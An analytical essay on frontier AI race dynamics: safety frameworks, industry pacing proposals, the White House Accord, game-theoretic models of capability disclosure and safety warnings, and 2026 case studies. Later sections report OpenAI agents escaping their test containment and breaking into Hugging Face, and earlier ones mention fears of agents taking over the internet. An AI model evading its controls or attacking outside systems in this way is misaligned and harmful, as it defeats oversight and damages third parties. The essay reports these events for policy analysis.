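At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded these twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent and measure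 the quality of the written policies, not whether companies followed them.

Neither study tests the promise to stop, which binds a company only once it concludes that it can't make a model safe enough. A company could also avoid that conclusion by moving its thresholds.

Anthropic's own account suggests that a promise is easier to keep when the safeguards it requires are affordable. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and it revised its safety policy before reaching the levels it expected to be much harder to meet. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks soon afterwards. That may be partly right, but the British government had also asked leading companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. If other companies did copy Anthropic's promises, they may also copy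 its retreat, which is one of Williams and Freund's worries.

### From Davos to the September essay

Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. Amodei also wanted more time but thought an agreement with foreign adversaries would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and they could work it out.

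Amodei made a more detailed proposal on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks, including the breach of Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group could take over the internet within six to twelve months. His plan had three steps:

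1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which doesn't slow development by itself. It could still help with the waiting problem, because conditional promises work better when each company learns quickly what the others are doing. The limits on speed depend on other companies and on governments. Berkowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese competitors.

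The endorsements came within nine hours. Musk quoted the essay and wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis was more reserved and wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". In the messages Berkowitz quotes, none of the three names a model to delay or a date to begin, so a company that meant to keep racing could have sent any of them.

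David Sacks targeted this weakness the same night by challenging the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Until a developer acts, outsiders can't tell whether it is waiting for its rivals or never intends to slow down. Sacks also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. If he believed that, he was daring the companies to do something he thought harmful, so his challenge is better read as a test of their sincerity than as advice.

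Over the next few days, Altman went somewhat further than endorsement. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. That removed one excuse for delaying safety work, though he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down.

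### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

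For two months the accord had no official deadlines. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and they agreed on dates for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding.

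A shared deadline helps with the waiting problem, because no company has to hire auditors before the others. All six can also see who misses the deadline, and a company that misses it may lose favour with the government. But the terms cover how companies supervise themselves, and a developer could meet every deadline without slowing down. The accord therefore addresses the first of Amodei's steps more than the second.

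### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. It proposes legislation and lists actions that Anthropic had taken or would take on its own. The company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

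Under its new promise, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. He would like a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, roughly four to six times as long. The difference suggests roughly how much less Anthropic is willing to hold back when its rivals don't have to do the same.

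| Company | What its leaders endorsed | What it did or promised by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing; the accord | Embedded evaluators at work; pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; a 14-day wait promised |
| OpenAI | Pacing; the accord | Embedded evaluators promised; parts of the work on Astra paused in August, before the essay; GPT-6.1 Astra withheld in September |
| Google | The direction of Amodei's plan; the accord | No delay announced in Hassabis's endorsement |
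| SpaceX | Amodei's essay; the accord | No delay announced in Musk's endorsement |
| Meta and Nvidia | The accord | Only the accord's shared deadlines |

The pretraining delay is the largest sacrifice on Anthropic's list. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay gives up almost half the lead. But part of the time went into protecting the weights, which a company would want to do for commercial reasons too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the delay ran from November to January and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay was published. Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

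The 14-day wait is probably a smaller sacrifice, because Anthropic can sell the new model during those two weeks and keep using its earlier models for research. Rivals can't see what Anthropic uses a model for, so the promise's credibility depends on how much access the evaluators have.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back between August and November, but neither publicly made its delay conditional on the other's. Rivals therefore faced no announced penalty for speeding up and had no public offer to slow down together.

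### The argument over stopping alone

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise far too small. He supposes that six more generations of models will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer control. Waiting 14 days after each one gains 84 days, even if nobody makes progress in the meantime. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do.

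This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply. In the terms of the models above, Häggström believes the danger is so great that a developer does better to be careful even if its rival races. Stopping could also raise awareness. A company that gave up its business because it thought its product too dangerous would be sending a very costly signal, which might persuade governments and rivals whom no essay could. If it persuaded nobody, the other companies would continue and the world would lose whatever good the careful company was doing.

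Amodei replies that stopping is infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. This promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement instead of its rivals' conduct, and outsiders have little means of telling whether the condition has been met.

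He also believes that Anthropic does more good by competing, through what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer can benefit from making a unilateral promise, because it gains staff and its rivals have to match the promise to compete. This would make care more profitable without any agreement. It works best when the recruits are worth more to the developer than what it gives up, which probably would not be true of a long pause.

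In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that by trying to stay ahead so it can lead on safety, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build faster, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that the Race to the Top still works for a company in second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes the second concession as a reason not to race for the lead. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruits, who may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

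## Does revealing how advanced one is calm a race or speed it up?

Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build faster assumes that those rivals know how far ahead Anthropic is. A developer has some control over what its rivals know through capability disclosure, which means showing outsiders how advanced its models or methods are, for example with test results, demonstrations, research papers or published weights. A rival that learns it is behind may slow down because it sees no chance of winning, or speed up because it thinks it can still catch up.

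Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the simplest model of how such knowledge affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the winner's project succeeds is the winner's own safety level *s*, and if it doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster.

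In the model, a team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *s* is *µ*/(*en*), and the teams choose complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

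If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which means weaker teams take more risks. The strongest team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

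The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing its own capability, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public. In the first two rows, making them public is more dangerous because it reveals near-ties, which are more common than races where both teams are weak. Doubling *µ* roughly halves the chance of a near-tie but cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter.

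Revealing capabilities is safer in the third row. Every team there is weak enough to take risks with safety if it knows only its own capability, but a leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness is therefore safer when enmity is low and capability matters little, although they present their main result as a case where teams would be better off not knowing.

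### When the stronger side can lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They write about two states building a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics doesn't require the competitors to be states. A side whose score is higher by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a side wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

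The equilibria keep the same general shape. Sides that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level. A side that knows only its own capability is more careful the stronger it is. When both capabilities are public, each side's care depends on the size of the gap, and a near-tie is the most dangerous. But whether private or public capabilities are safer now depends on *m*. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that.

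The reason is that cutting corners helps a side less when luck matters more. In a tie, lowering safety by 0.01 raises a side's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if *m* is 20, but by only 1.5 points if *m* is 6. Two sides that know they are level therefore become much more careful as *m* falls. Sides that can't see each other's progress don't know whether they are level, so they adjust less, and weak ones keep taking risks.

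Whether openness would make AI safer thus depends partly on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI fits that description if a larger training run reliably gives a better model, but less well if the next advance depends on an idea that anyone might have. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and the crossover at 6 comes from one set of invented numbers.

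A second change to the model, letting the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, makes every race more dangerous. Each side's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they reduce the risk less because its rival's carelessness can also cause a disaster. When the two sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, sides that know nothing may choose only half as much safety as before. This version seems closer to AI development, because an AI system can do harm even if its developer is in second place.

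Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were mass-producing long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up the race. The Americans had no proof either way, believed they were behind, and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated a narrow lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

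The missile case suggests that a developer who exaggerates to discourage rivals could make them speed up instead. But these examples are a weak test of the model, because the United States sped up after both the unproven boast and the public demonstration. The model fits both responses only if one gap counts as large and the other as small.

### Discouragement and pursuit

In both models, what the competitors know is fixed in advance. Economists who study patent races have asked what firms would choose to reveal. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) considers two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort is its expected rate of breakthroughs, and its cost rises with the square of its effort. The table shows the equilibrium efforts when each firm can see the other's progress, assuming that the patent is worth 1, the cost is half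 the square of effort, and firms value future and present income equally.

| Own breakthroughs | Rival's breakthroughs | Own effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

News of a rival's breakthrough can slow a firm down or speed it up, depending on how far along the firm is. A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30 per cent when its rival makes one, an effect called discouragement. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by about three quarters when its rival catches up. This response is called pursuit, which means speeding up after learning something about a competitor.

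Kocourek then considers a race in which neither firm can see the other's progress, but a firm can prove a breakthrough without giving away the technology, for instance by showing a working prototype. Doing this discourages a rival that is still behind, but spurs on a rival that has secretly had its own breakthrough or will soon have one. The firm also puts itself at a disadvantage, because the rival now knows where both stand and will never reveal its own success in return.

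In the numerical results, firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only if research is so hard that the rival will probably be stuck for a long time. If research is easy, they stay silent. If the difficulty is in between, each firm would like the other to reveal first. By this logic, leading AI companies should mostly stay silent, because they are so close in the race. They announce their progress anyway, presumably because the announcements also reach customers, investors and recruits, whom the model leaves out.

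In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) argues that the effect of revealing an advance depends on what a rival gains by moving early. The news makes hurrying more valuable if there is still a market to compete for, but if the lead is insurmountable, it makes hurrying less valuable and the rival invests less. Ding summarizes two working papers on attempts to use this second effect. Kocourek and Kováč (2026), in a paper with the same title as Kocourek's earlier one, work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) add that a milestone also proves the goal is feasible, which encourages the rival even as the wider lead discourages it. In their model, firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

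Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leader may publish results that help its rival, because doing so shows commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to quit. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that firms conceal their advances when the rewards for winning are very large, and that this concealment slows innovation overall. If the prize in AI is as large as developers believe, they have strong reasons to conceal their advances.

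A competitor with little hope of winning may still take large risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states. If hostility between them is moderate, the state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wide gap can increase the danger, because the weaker state would accept a large risk to avoid losing. A company facing bankruptcy might reason the same way.

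The best evidence on real firms comes from the drug industry, where companies register their clinical trials publicly. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found both responses in individual drug projects. Companies invested less in a type of treatment after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early trial of that type, and more after a weak rival did. Competition also affects disclosure. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13 per cent less likely to report its own trial results.

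A competitor's success probably discourages AI companies less than it discourages drug companies. A drug company that wins a patent can exclude its rivals for years, so a strong competitor's early success is a good reason to work on something else. An AI company that comes second can often release a similar model within months and still find customers.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) gives an unusually clear account of a developer trying to catch up after hearing rumours of someone else's success. The paper concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, which is one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a prize. On September 1, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven, and it immediately set a new internal model to work on all those still open. The system found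 a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the group that produced it had around 10,000 agents working at once.

The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who were working together privately. OpenAI believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, but their result was on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. A false rumour therefore prompted the effort, not a developer's decision to disclose its progress. When a company says nothing about its progress, its rivals may act on whatever they hear.

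Buckmaster and Alpöge also rushed, publishing their papers before they had made the computer-written proofs readable. Buckmaster blamed outside pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed as a test of whether researchers can safely use a leading company's tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says it saw none of the pair's work before they released it, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

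OpenAI attributes its effort to both the rumour and a sudden improvement in a model it had been training since August 28, so it might have tried the same problems a week or a month later without hearing anything. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleges that it changed its approach after learning of the pair's work. On that account, the rumour redirected an existing project instead of starting one. Ding cites the episode as a documented case of a developer responding to news of progress, which is a fair description of the timing.

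This case is weaker evidence about safety. OpenAI applied an existing model to new problems and says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. Its pursuit involved using a great deal of computing power quickly, which differs from skipping tests or bringing forward a more dangerous system.

Outsiders would also hear much more about cases like this, in which a company speeds up to catch a rival, even if companies were discouraged just as often. A company that speeds up has a product or a proof to announce and may enjoy telling the story, while one that drops a project because a rival is too far ahead seldom says so.

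### Giving away methods and weights

A test score shows rivals how far ahead a developer is, while a research paper or a set of published weights also helps them catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that openness about goals and safety methods was probably good in the long term too. But he thought that sharing code and scientific results, and possibly information about capabilities, could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrives. The winner's lead might then be too small to allow any safety measure that causes a delay.

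In the 2013 model, with public capabilities and *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it publishes methods that cut its lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80 per cent. Openness also lets outsiders find faults and makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of AI to itself, but the model doesn't account for either effect.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer in a race wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best competitor, or as little as possible behind. Opening a model brings its developer help from the wider community, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits, but it also moves every rival forward. A developer therefore opens its model if it would gain more than its best competitor would.

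Suppose three developers' progress stands at 10, 9 and 5, and a developer gains 1 by opening its model. If the leader opens its model, each rival gains 2. The leader and the runner-up would then both be at 11, so the leader keeps its model closed to protect its lead. The others would learn less from the third developer's model, gaining only 0.2 each. By opening it, the third developer moves to 6 while the leader moves to 10.2, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 4.2. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are behind have the most reason to open their models. They measure the benefit to society by total scientific progress, so they count a faster race as a gain and leave out its danger.

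Developers' stated motives fit this fairly well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was ahead of its competitors, and it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's size or training. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was behind, argued in 2024 for publishing model weights. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business model and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later, as Meta spent heavily to catch up, he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Both companies described their policies as good for the world, and those policies also suited their positions in the race.

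The Chinese company DeepSeek revealed more than most developers when, on January 20, 2025, it published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 came close on several tests to o1, whose methods OpenAI had kept secret. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

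Rivals responded quickly. Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would bring them forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and compared it directly with an earlier DeepSeek model. At least one competitor's public response was about policy rather than speed. Amodei published an essay calling for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

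Altman's remark is the strongest evidence of pursuit, because he stated the intention himself. But he had already said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, and it did, so its release date doesn't show that R1 sped anything up. Finding out whether R1 did would require OpenAI's internal schedule from before January 20 and a way to separate the effect of a new competitor from the effect of its published methods. A developer's next model may improve because of what the developer learned from DeepSeek's paper rather than because of competition.

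R1 may also have made OpenAI more open. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of two models. This would fit the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, because once DeepSeek had given away a strong reasoning model, another would help OpenAI's competitors less.

The AI industry seems to have become less open about how it builds its models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers publish, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and how the models are used. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall comes from the index adding new criteria and new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. Developers disclosed least about training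 data, computing power and how people use their models.

The index is weak evidence of secrecy about capability, since most developers still advertise their test results. Competitors can compare published models closely, although a company's best internal model may be well ahead of them. They learn less about how to build such models, which limits the copying that worried Bostrom. But the danger in the 2013 race model remains, because two teams in it take the greatest risks when both can see that they are almost level.

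## Do safety warnings restrain rivals or spur them on?

A safety warning is published evidence that an AI model has a dangerous ability or has behaved dangerously. Defenders, such as the people who maintain vulnerable software, can use it to learn what to fix. Competitors learn that the danger is real, which gives them a reason to be careful. They may also conclude that the developer who issued the warning is ahead, because dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced models. In a model from November 2026, Ding works out which effect is stronger.

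### How a true warning can cause pursuit

Developer A tests its model and privately learns whether the model is hazardous. A also knows whether its progress is advanced, meaning that it has passed a milestone but a rival could still catch up. If A finds a hazard, it can publish verifiable evidence or stay silent. If it finds none, it has no evidence to publish, so it can't fake a warning. The evidence proves the hazard but doesn't directly show A's progress. A's rival, B, then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

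In Ding's numerical example, speeding up raises B's payoff by 10 if A is advanced and by nothing otherwise. It also lowers B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if B knows of a hazard, because haste is then more likely to cause an accident that would hurt B too. After a warning, B therefore speeds up only if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced.

A's return from warning is the protection it gets from the defenders' response plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. To prepare a warning, A must validate the evidence and remove details that would help attackers, which lowers its payoff by an amount between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. When B speeds up, an advanced A loses 3 and a less advanced A loses 1, so advanced developers stay silent more often.

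Suppose the return is 4. If B never sped up after a warning, every developer that found a hazard and had a cost below 4 would publish. Since 70 per cent of developers that find a hazard are advanced, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced developers would publish only when their cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced developers, too few to make speeding up worthwhile for B. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 60.61 per cent of warnings, and exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and not.

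The defenders' response lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if B pursues, its haste raises the probability by 4. A warning therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of pursuit is below 75 per cent.

| A's return from a public warning | 0.75 (no outside reward) | 4 | 4, with a confidential channel | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that report a hazard | 3.41% | 18.18% | 31.25% | 33.33% |
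| Other developers that report a hazard | 5.30% | 28.28% | 32.64% | 50.00% |
| Chance of pursuit after a public warning | 11.36% | 60.61% | 8.33% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.0202 | −0.0244 | −0.1593 | +0.0767 |

The changes in risk are small because only a fifth of projects have a hazard and most of those hazards go unreported. With a return of 4, a warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 points on average, but developers issue one in only 4.24 per cent of projects. With a return of 7, developers report more often, but B always speeds up and each warning adds one point of risk. The safest return is about 2.5, where the risk falls by 0.0394 points.

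A government that subsidised warnings could easily miss this harm, because the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60 per cent up to a return of 6.6. The published warnings would look the same while pursuit became more common. Compulsory publication would be worse in this example, because B would know that 70 per cent of the senders were advanced and would always speed up, which would raise the overall risk by 0.2 points.

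### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose A can also report to defenders without B knowing. Fewer defenders get the report, so it lowers the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4. By reporting confidentially, an advanced developer gives up 0.25 but avoids a loss of 3 if B would have sped up in response to a public report. The two channels have the same expected return when the chance of B speeding up is 0.25 divided by 3, or 8.33 per cent.

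The chance that B speeds up settles at 8.33 per cent. If it were higher, every advanced developer would report confidentially and only the others would warn in public, so B would have no reason to speed up. If it were lower, nobody would use the confidential channel and B would always speed up. At that level, about a third of the advanced developers that report hazards do so confidentially. Developers of both kinds report more hazards than before, and the risk falls more than six times as far.

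### Why unrewarded warnings lower the risk

Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk if A's only benefit from issuing them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. A pays to prepare a warning and may lose business if B speeds up, so it issues one only if that makes an accident less likely, even after accounting for B's extra speed. Because A and B face the same accident, the warning also lowers the risk to B.

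This requires A to judge correctly how both the defenders and its rival will respond, and to gain nothing else from warning. A developer may publish a warning that makes an accident more likely if doing so brings it publicity, customers or legal protection. It may also publish if the warning protects its own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

Even where the guarantee holds, it may achieve little. In the example, A's return without outside rewards is 0.75, and developers keep about 96 per cent of hazards to themselves. With a return that low, there is also an equilibrium where nobody warns, because B would take any warning as a sign that the sender is advanced. Ding thinks this silence is unstable, since less advanced developers have the most to gain by warning.

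### When rivals suspect exaggeration

In Ding's model, B believes every warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) instead considers rivals who may suspect that a warning exaggerates the risk. In this model, two labs each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which fear of losing their position makes the labs demand too much evidence of risk before they act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both labs would gain from starting safety projects together once the risk of a disaster reached 20 per cent, but neither will go first until it reaches 60 per cent. If convincing evidence then puts the risk at 40 per cent, neither lab starts a project, even though both would gain if they started together.

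A lab may try to overcome this reluctance by showing only its most alarming evidence, but this can make its rival trust the evidence less. Suppose a dangerous model fails each safety test half the time, a safe one fails a tenth of the time, and the rival thinks the model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A failure on one randomly chosen test raises that estimate to 56 per cent. If the rival knows that the lab ran ten tests and would show only a failure, the same result raises it to just 28 per cent, because even a safe model would probably fail at least one of the ten.

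According to the paper, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence itself. But a rival that close may also be the one most able to respond by trying to catch up.

A rival may believe a warning and still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. A limited accident may convince developers that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but it barely reduces the pressure to deploy first. If a developer also thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, a greater danger gives it more reason to keep that rival from winning. In Ding's model, by contrast, the rival is more cautious because it expects its own haste to add to the danger.

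### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company would not make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

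Anthropic made part of its warning checkable. It published details of some software flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many other flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April.

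The announcement also advertised the model. Anthropic reported the highest scores of any model yet on several coding tests, so rivals could learn about its progress directly instead of inferring it from the hazard. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* adds that the dangerous abilities came from general improvements, not cybersecurity training. A rival making similar improvements could therefore expect to develop the same abilities. Anthropic also stood to gain attention and paying customers, since partners would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. Ding's guarantee for unrewarded warnings therefore doesn't cover this case.

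On the same day, the independent developer Simon Willison thought the restrictions sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Two weeks later, on a podcast, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". This is the suspicion described in the early-warning model, though Altman had a commercial reason to voice it whether or not he believed it. The flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed were real, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic exaggerated the wider danger.

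On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving vetted cybersecurity defenders special access to its models. The timing suggests OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's schedule. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up the next training run.

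### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's main safety warning of 2026 concerned a failure to control its models. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported on July 16 that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible. By then OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret, so its choice differed from the one in Ding's model.

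Competitors soon asked OpenAI for more information. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark passed on a suspicion that OpenAI had kept training the same model after its agents began breaking into company systems, and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. Both had good safety reasons to ask, but they also worked for companies that could benefit from OpenAI's embarrassment.

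In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

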